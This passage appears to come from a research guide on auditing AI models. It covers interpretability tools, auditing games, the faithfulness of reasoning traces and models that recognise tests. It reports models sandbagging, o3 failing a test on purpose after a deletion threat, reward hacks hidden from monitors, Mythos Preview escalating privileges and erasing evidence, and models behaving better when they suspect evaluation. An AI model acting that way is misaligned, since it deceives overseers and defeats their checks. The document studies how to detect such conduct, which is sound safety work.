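The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often had the right theme but false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentioned, so they read the descriptions for repeated themes instead. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder off on implausible statements. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a description is correct. In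 *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that some descriptions became less useful for auditing with extended training, even as reconstruction kept improving.

A related tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. An evaluator can ask it whether the model being tested is hiding something.

### Steering

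Reading an activation can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this by changing the activation and watching what happens. The evaluator runs the model on contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest versions of the same exchange, and subtracts the average activations to get a direction **v**. The evaluator then adds a multiple of **v** while the model writes:

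**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Steering changes a model's response, and the evaluator compares the changed response with the normal one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of this method to check a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. The model was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

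Strong steering pushes a model into states it would never reach by itself, so steering can create the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty and found that the models often confessed to faults they did not have. Developers also use steering to make a model less likely to treat a test as a test, which raises the same worry.

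### Comparing two checkpoints

If a model's latest round of training introduced an unwanted behavior, an evaluator may be able to find it by comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 10,000 exchanges, subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences. They translated the average into the words it made more likely. They also used it to steer the model on unrelated prompts. A model trained to treat false claims about baking as true might then mention cakes in answers about something else. An AI investigator used the results to guess what training had changed.

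The comparison gives clues about what changed, but not about whether the change is harmful. It also works best when training had a single narrow purpose. Researchers had already found that mixing unrelated material into the training data made the hidden habit harder to find. The final training of a frontier model changes many things at once, so the average difference would probably be much harder to interpret.

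### Fine-tuning and perturbing the model

Evaluators can also change a model's weights or activations and test it again, without interpreting them. Che and colleagues used this approach to check whether "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, actually removes it. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. This produced 65 models, counting intermediate checkpoints and one that other researchers had published. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt-based attacks and six that altered the model itself.

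The table shows how the original model and the best versions from four of the methods scored on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would get about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best attack through the prompt | Best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
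| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting would have seemed almost perfect to an evaluator limited to prompts, but fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples restored most of the lost performance. That is probably too little training to teach the model the subject from scratch. Only tamper attack resistance held up well, and it left the model barely fluent.

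For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues also tried an attack that UK AISI had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. They therefore suggest using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks could achieve. The estimate may be too cautious for a closed model whose users cannot alter the weights. The experiments also covered only one fairly small model and its variants.

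Developers' own tests of resistance to tampering deserve some suspicion. According to *TamperBench* (2026), which offers a common toolkit for such tests, researchers often report that their new defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best fail after several hundred steps.

A cruder method is to add random noise to the weights. If a model is holding back, the noise might disrupt whatever makes it do so, and its score could rise, whereas the score of a model that isn't holding back would fall. Taylor and colleagues divided each model's best accuracy under noise by its normal accuracy. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the model was underperforming and 1.04 where it wasn't, a difference too small and inconsistent to show that a model is holding back.

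### Auditing games

To test whether these methods work, researchers need models with known hidden behaviours. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a secret objective connected with reward hacking. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, so the result shows that such an audit can succeed but gives little evidence of how much the internal methods contributed.

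In Taylor and colleagues' game, auditors had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. Two were, and two of the other three behaved oddly in ways meant to arouse suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours to work with transcripts, prompts and probes, but classified only one model correctly. They missed Cedar, a sandbagging model that imitated a much weaker one on most tasks, and declared it the only model fit for release. They also suspected all three models that were not sandbagging, including a small public model padded with layers that did nothing.

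Cedar's transcripts contained nothing incriminating, yet a probe of its internals gave high deception scores across many tasks. The probe picked up something that the auditors could not find in Cedar's behaviour, but they didn't trust it enough to act on it. Their distrust was understandable, given how the probe reacted to double negatives.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration exposed Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one of the honest models. But the auditors dropped their earlier, correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagger. Fine-tuning it on other tasks had failed to raise its score on the hacking challenges where it held back. The number of correct verdicts therefore rose only from one to two out of five, and tossing a coin for each model would have done slightly better on average. Later tests suggest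 that fine-tuning Oak on the hacking challenges would have exposed it, but the auditors had run out of time to try this. Probes that Taylor and colleagues trained after the game specifically to recognise sandbagging would have missed Oak too. One team and five models are too few to estimate how often any method works. The underperformance was also artificial, because the models had learned it directly and did not have to reason about when to fail. A model that chose to sandbag might be easier to catch, or might resist the fine-tuning used to expose it.

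Sheshadri and colleagues made auditing games repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only use ordinary conversation.

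The best tools were behavioural. One has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and a third forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. When a second AI system generated many varied prompts for these tools, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the false confessions misled the agent.

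Internal tools helped with some models. The agent found a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two of the behavioural tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models not to confess, using two methods, and on models trained with the more effective method, internal tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence but the agent failed to use it well. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about programming competitions, but the agent asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

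### When can the model's own explanation replace internal tools?

A behavioural method may outperform one that examines internals only because the model explains its own behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, under a hidden rule. Some of the models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra evidence, and had to predict the others. The table shows the agent's accuracy.

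| Evidence | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| With simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked best when it was truthful. When it wasn't, only gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of gradients, helped. Both estimate how strongly each part of the input influences the decision. Sparse autoencoders mostly failed because their features showed which facts the model had read, such as a car's colour, but not which facts affected its decision, which is what an auditor usually wants to know.

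Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked the same question about behaviour that nobody had planted. They searched many ordinary conversations for surprising mistakes and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

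Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict from a transcript whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone, and the same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in 0.6% of cases.

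This is probably the best evidence for the sceptics, because the behaviours arose naturally. But it tests the explanation of known behaviours, and auditors often need clues to unknown ones. Natural language autoencoders have done better at providing such clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the model from Marks and colleagues' game, and those with an autoencoder found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than those without. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at only 12% to 15%, though that is four to five times the rate of the alternatives.

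A capable reader may also need less help from a model's internals. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge traits of essay writers, such as their native language. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the essays. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essays, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either.

### Are the test models realistic?

All the games with planted behaviours share a weakness, because the way a behaviour is planted affects how easily auditors can find it. Szablewski and colleagues gave small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The internal tools still did far better on some versions than on others, and no method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect.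 Versions that learned the quirk during the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, were often among the hardest. Models that learned it by imitating another quirky model were usually harder still.

These results suggest that the games make internal methods look better than they are, but the bias can also go the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training in a hidden behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models more gently and tested them with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into the words they would make the model likely to write. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the better the logit lens tended to reveal the hidden rule. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain the tool's poor results in *Pando*. Nobody yet knows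 which kind of planted behaviour best resembles a fault in a frontier model, so a tool's success rate in a game only weakly predicts its success in a real audit.

### What developers have used internal evidence for

Anthropic has used internal methods in several audits of its 2026 models, most often to explain behaviour that staff had already noticed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that output from natural language autoencoders suggested the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. According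 to Bazzani and Mossing, the autoencoder's output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

Examining models' internals has also revealed things that staff could not have seen in the transcripts. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that in 6.5% of cases, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without saying so, and that the model voiced this suspicion in 0.8%. Anthropic also steered Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to suppress the suspicion.

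In these examples Anthropic was diagnosing faults and looking for warning signs, which is a more modest use of the methods than certifying that a model has no hidden goals, and one that suits them better. The language case is the strongest because the faulty training data independently confirmed the explanation. There is no comparable way to confirm that Mythos Preview "wanted" to avoid detection.

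### The dispute over internal evidence

Apollo Research argues that evaluators now need internal access, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test, and safety training may teach it to conceal its reasoning. It holds that activations are harder to disguise than words. Cedar provides some support for this view, though the team that trained it was not allowed to train it against internal detectors. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models trained this way can fool the detectors.

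Sceptics can point to the games, where behavioural tools often did as well or better, and to the lack of ground truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot check their readings of a model's suspicions directly, because its beliefs are unobservable, so they check that the readings rise and fall when they should. Some claims in the descriptions can be checked against the text, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes a study in which nearly every description contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. That study concluded that the claims nobody can check deserve little trust either.

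Much of the disagreement comes from treating all internal methods as the same. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists three things that black-box tests cannot reliably detect: suppressed capabilities, dangerous knowledge that training failed to remove, and covert mechanisms. The case for access is strong for the first two, because fine-tuning recovers them far better than prompting does. But fine-tuning does not require understanding the model, and it produces an ordinary test score that others can check.

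Evaluators would most need to read a model's internals to find covert mechanisms, such as a hidden loyalty, but the record there is mixed. A probe result or a written description is best treated as a lead. If it suggests that a model is hiding something, the evaluator can look for the behaviour, search the training data or change the prompt and see whether the prediction holds. A result that finds nothing is informative only if the same tool, at the same threshold, has caught comparable behaviour in models known to have it. The *Lottery* results show how much such a test depends on which models the evaluator chose.

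## Reading the model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is already in words, unlike the activations that probes and autoencoders try to put into terms people can understand. An evaluator can read this text, known as a trace, without special tools, and can have another language model read thousands more traces for the price of the tokens.

### Why evaluators read traces

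Suppose a model gives a useless answer to a question about growing a virus and scores zero. Its reasoning trace might show that it refused, judging the question dangerous and keeping the reply vague; that it sandbagged, working out the right answer and then giving a wrong one; or that it confused two laboratory techniques. Only the last suggests that the model lacks the knowledge.

Traces also seem to help catch misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at ICML in 2026, compared monitors given a model's reasoning with monitors given only its actions. It found that reading the reasoning worked better in practical settings, and that longer traces usually revealed more. Frontier models were generally but not perfectly "monitorable". UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence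 what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Competing developers agree that written reasoning is valuable evidence. The contributors to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI. The paper describes written reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety, but says that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. It asks developers to consider how their training decisions might affect that opportunity.

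Ordinary users of closed models often see only a summary of the reasoning, which can omit the sentence an evaluator needs. With open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1, anyone can read the whole trace. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to traces to assess deception, sandbagging and awareness of being tested. In one test, Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered every question correctly on two sets, which looked reassuring. But many traces showed that it suspected a test, a reason for caution that an evaluator with only the answers would have missed.

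### Planting a hint

A trace is "faithful" if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Nobody can check this directly for a frontier model, so researchers introduce a known influence on the answer and see whether the trace mentions it. This method goes back at least to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, and found that the feature changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

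The usual version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

The faithfulness score is then

faithfulness = switches with the hint mentioned / switches to the hinted option

Models also change their answers by chance, so some switches are not caused by the hint. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions with four options each. After the hint, the model switches to the hinted option on 40 questions and to one of the two other new options on 8. Chance switches probably fall about equally on each new option, so roughly 4 of the 40 were due to chance and the hint caused the other 36. If 9 traces mention the hint, the corrected score is 9/36, or 25%, rather than 9/40.

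Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this kind of test at Anthropic on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, using six kinds of hint, some correct and some deliberately wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* gives examples. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, while another stated that the model had unauthorised access to the system and then supplied the answer. The second kind matters more for safety, because a model that uses such information without saying so is concealing something its user would want to know.

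Chen and colleagues found that when the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. Faithfulness was lower on harder questions. In relative terms, it fell by 44% for Claude and 32% for R1 between MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the more difficult GPQA. The models also almost never mentioned reward hacks in their reasoning. Training them with rewards for correct answers improved faithfulness only slightly. The researchers concluded that reading traces could help to spot bad behaviour during training and testing, but is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least where the model can do the task without writing anything down.

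These results are a problem for anyone who treats a trace as an explanation, and many researchers do. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, where a wrong explanation could be dangerous, 17 of 27 did so.

The hint test works only if the model uses the hint, and it tests a very easy kind of concealment. A LessWrong commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out that a model can notice a hint and copy the answer with almost no reasoning, so its failure to mention the hint shows little about behaviour that takes long and difficult thought. For example, a model that planned to behave well in training to avoid being modified might have to work out the plan in writing.

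### Can an unfaithful trace still be useful?

METR took up this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025). It accepts that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value, but calls consistent faithfulness a very high bar that most safety work may not need. METR suggests thinking of the trace as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. An incomplete scratchpad can still contain the reasoning that the model could not do without writing it down.

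METR repeated and modified hint tests that Anthropic had used, making some of the hints too hard for a model to exploit without writing out its reasoning. PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness* reports that when the task needed written reasoning, the models were almost always faithful about the steps. METR also built a detector that identified with high accuracy whether a model had used a hint, even when the trace was unfaithful. An unfaithful trace can still contain evidence that a hint was used, such as a difficult answer reached after too little work.

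METR's and Anthropic's results fit together quite well, because Anthropic's apply when a model can misbehave without writing out its reasoning and METR's apply when it can't. Which results apply therefore depends largely on how much a model can do without written reasoning, and this changes from one generation of models to the next.

### When training penalises the words

Developers can also make the trace less reliable as evidence through training. In reinforcement learning, a grader decides which of the model's outputs earn a reward. If the grader penalises cheating and can read the trace, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. The second is often easier to learn, because the model still benefits from cheating.

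In a small training run, not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning traces, while features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that were silent, meaning that the model did not mention them, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

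If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the figures together imply that every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone tracking only the suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The best evidence that the penalty was responsible is that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning. One small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but the mechanism is simple enough that it would be surprising if it never occurred there.

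### Reasoning without writing

Reasoning traces may become less informative even if the developer does nothing to them directly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, tracked two abilities that could make traces less useful. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. The second is controllability, or how well a model can shape its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding a certain word.

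The first ability improves with the base model, the network as it stands after the initial training on text. Researchers measure how well a base model predicts text by its perplexity. If the model gave the correct tokens of an unseen passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps. Developers lower perplexity because this makes models more capable in general, so they are unlikely to stop just to keep reasoning traces readable.

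Some changes of architecture have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each word. OpenAI says in Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The architecture may not be the cause, since a new model differs from its predecessors in many ways. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task its models can complete without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

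The evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning has shifted within a year. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at this, and that they got worse with more post-training and more time to think. This was good news, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it. But OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. Cheng adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

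OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies. A model might be able to reason silently but still write everything down, or be able to hide a word on request but never try to hide a plan. OpenAI nevertheless expects traces to become harder to use as models become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded from UK AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

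Training might also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information. If *H* stands for uncertainty, *X* for the prompt, *C* for the trace and *Y* for the output, the quantity is

*I*(*C*; *Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*)

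One training reward measures how much better someone who knows the prompt could predict the output after also reading the reasoning trace. The reward uses neither a monitor nor a list of forbidden thoughts, so it does not directly encourage the model to avoid incriminating words. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose traces had become less revealing through earlier training, and monitoring improved for all three. The reward also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged traces.

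The method is promising, but it rewards traces that predict the model's output, which is slightly different from what evaluators need. A trace that stated the answer in its first line would predict the output perfectly but reveal nothing about why the model chose it.

### How much weight a trace can bear

An incriminating trace is much stronger evidence than a clean one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model cheated on a task. If it cheated, there is a 25% chance that the trace gives it away, which is how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints. If it was honest, there is a 1% chance that the trace looks guilty anyway. By Bayes' rule, an incriminating trace raises the probability of cheating to

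(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 74%

A trace with no sign of cheating lowers the probability that the model cheated only from 10% to about 8%. If cheating showed up in the trace 95% of the time, a clean trace would lower that probability to about 0.6%.

Even at 74%, an incriminating trace still needs checking, because models can consider shortcuts and then reject them, or write fiction when a user asks. The evaluator should find the step in the run where the model acted on the thought. If a trace describes a plan to fail a question on purpose, the wrong answer should follow, and the model should get similar questions right when it has no reason to fail.

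A clean reasoning trace is stronger evidence of good behaviour if the model could not have misbehaved without writing out its reasoning. Evaluators can test this by switching the reasoning off, or telling the model to answer immediately, and seeing whether it can still do the harmful part of the task. A clean trace means little if the model still succeeds and deserves more trust if it repeatedly fails, although a model that cannot do a task in a single step might still spread hidden work over several innocent-looking steps. As with probes, evaluators should also check that their monitor catches comparable misbehaviour in models known to have it.

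Evaluators should also ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the reasoning. A policy against doing so doesn't rule it out, since Google's penalty was accidental, so the developer should check what its graders could see. If the graders could see the traces, the evaluator has only summaries, or the model can do the harmful step without writing it out, a claim based on the reasoning needs other support. Records of the model's actions are the obvious place to start. For a suspected hidden ability, fine-tuning is a better test than reading more traces, and a probe may provide a lead when the text contains none.

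## Testing a model that may recognise the test

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note threatening to delete models that scored well. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

Evaluation awareness can make a model look weaker on a capability test or better behaved on a propensity test. To correct for it, an evaluator needs to know how often the model suspects it is being tested and whether that suspicion changes its behaviour.

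### Asking, counting and probing

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it, after it has finished a task, whether the task was a test or real use. The answer does not show whether the model suspected a test while it was working, because the question itself may have raised the idea. A model that always answers "test" would also identify every test correctly, so evaluators have to ask about real conversations too and count how often the model wrongly calls them tests.

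Developers more often count how many times a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. A second language model, acting as a judge, reads the written reasoning and flags statements such as "this looks like a test". Rates from different papers are hard to compare because their judges use different scales and criteria. The judge in *Value Leakage* (2026) scores awareness from 1 to 7 and treats remarks about a simulated environment as awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a scale from 0 to 3 and told the judge to choose the lower score when unsure.

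Counting mentions also misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's tests of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an evaluator who only counted mentions would have thought that awareness had declined. O'Brien cites the same Anthropic report but gives 72% and 80% for the tests identified when asked, so the size of the increase is uncertain, though both accounts report one.

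Evaluators with white-box access can check a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test, even when those signs don't appear in its output. Heidari and colleagues built linear probes from 16 pairs of statements, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and tried them on six open-weight models. Given one benchmark prompt and one real user's prompt, the best probe for each model told them apart more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the benchmark prompts in this comparison came from a single test of honesty, so the probes may have partly detected that test's style.

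The correlation between the probes' scores and the judge's also never exceeded 0.19, and the judge gave at least 93.9% of each model's outputs a score of 0. The models may have suspected a test without mentioning it, or the probes may have detected test-like prompts from which the models concluded nothing. These data can't distinguish the two explanations, because nobody knows what the model recognised on a given prompt.

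Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply that missing answer. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations, or the symbol, in its reasoning. The resulting model printed § when it recognised a test but rarely mentioned the test in words. It printed § on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and in 14.8% of conversations with real users.

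The researchers then checked whether tools that read the model's activations could predict the symbol before it appeared. They tried ten linear probes, an activation oracle and 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. None consistently did better than chance.

However, the symbol is an imperfect label. On one set of scenarios designed to tempt AI agents into misbehaving, the original model voiced suspicion in 13.5% of runs, but the trained model printed the symbol in only 0.2%. Even when the trained model's instructions stated that it was in an evaluation, it printed the symbol in only 0.4% of runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about exam questions than about the agent tests where awareness matters most. Evaluators still have good reason not to treat a probe that detects no suspicion as proof that the model had none.

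### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Comparing runs in which the model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't is a poor way to tell whether recognition changes its behaviour, because contrived scenarios tend to arouse more suspicion and may also tempt the model in stranger ways. Evaluators get better evidence by varying the model's suspicion while keeping the scenario the same.

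Apollo Research edited o3's written reasoning partway through a run to test whether thoughts about being tested affected its behaviour. When the researchers removed such thoughts, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted them, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differed, so the two experiments don't give a single figure for the effect, but both suggest that o3 behaved better when it thought about being tested. Even 24.2% may underestimate the rate in real use, since deleting a sentence doesn't necessarily remove the suspicion behind it.

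Other models seem to react less than o3. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who also inserted and removed statements of awareness, but in open-weight reasoning models, and found at most small effects on the answers. They also cite Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that changing the awareness of several models shifted their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary separately. A high rate of awareness is therefore a reason to check whether it affects behaviour, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that the effect found in o3 applies to another model.

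A short formula shows why the effect matters. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *p*ₛ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *p*ᵤ its rate in the rest. The test then measures a mixture:

measured rate = *s* × *p*ₛ + (1 − *s*) × *p*ᵤ

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but does so in 5% of other runs. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test runs, the measured rate is 0.04 × 5%, or 0.2%. If it never suspects a test with real users, its rate among them would be 5%, which is 25 times higher. If the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test, the measured rate is right however suspicious the model is.

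### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Needham and colleagues (2025) asked frontier models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. Donnelly and colleagues report that the models did this well above chance. The study showed that models could recognise tests when asked, but not how often they did so unprompted or whether they acted on it.

In 2026, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when high scores threatened its release. OpenAI reports moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected, without being prompted, that it was in an alignment test in 52% of the samples with this threat and 0% of the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 still did not underperform on either set of questions, and it scored 99.6% on another sandbagging task.

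Perhaps GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag, or perhaps it answered honestly because it recognised a test of its honesty. The 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion favour the first explanation, because the model answered correctly there too. They would be stronger evidence if Apollo Research could rule out unstated suspicion.

Such a figure depends heavily on the measure. Anthropic found signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites another Anthropic finding, that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts.

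The highest figure comes from UK AISI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true, and a careful agent might raise the question routinely. The figure covers only one test of one model, so it can't be combined with GPT-5.5's 52% to calculate a trend. But if a model raises the question in almost every run, the evaluator has very few runs in which it clearly did not.

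### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system completes 1,000 runs without misbehaving (an illustrative figure, not one from UK AISI's test). By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

Now suppose that the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and that its behaviour under suspicion reveals nothing about its behaviour otherwise. Only 40 runs are left to bound *p*ᵤ. For so few runs the exact formula is slightly better than the rule of three:

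(1 − *p*ᵤ)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *p*ᵤ = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

The same clean test record is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3% or 7% on requests that don't arouse the model's suspicion. In a million such requests, the lower rate would produce 3,000 failures and the higher 70,000.

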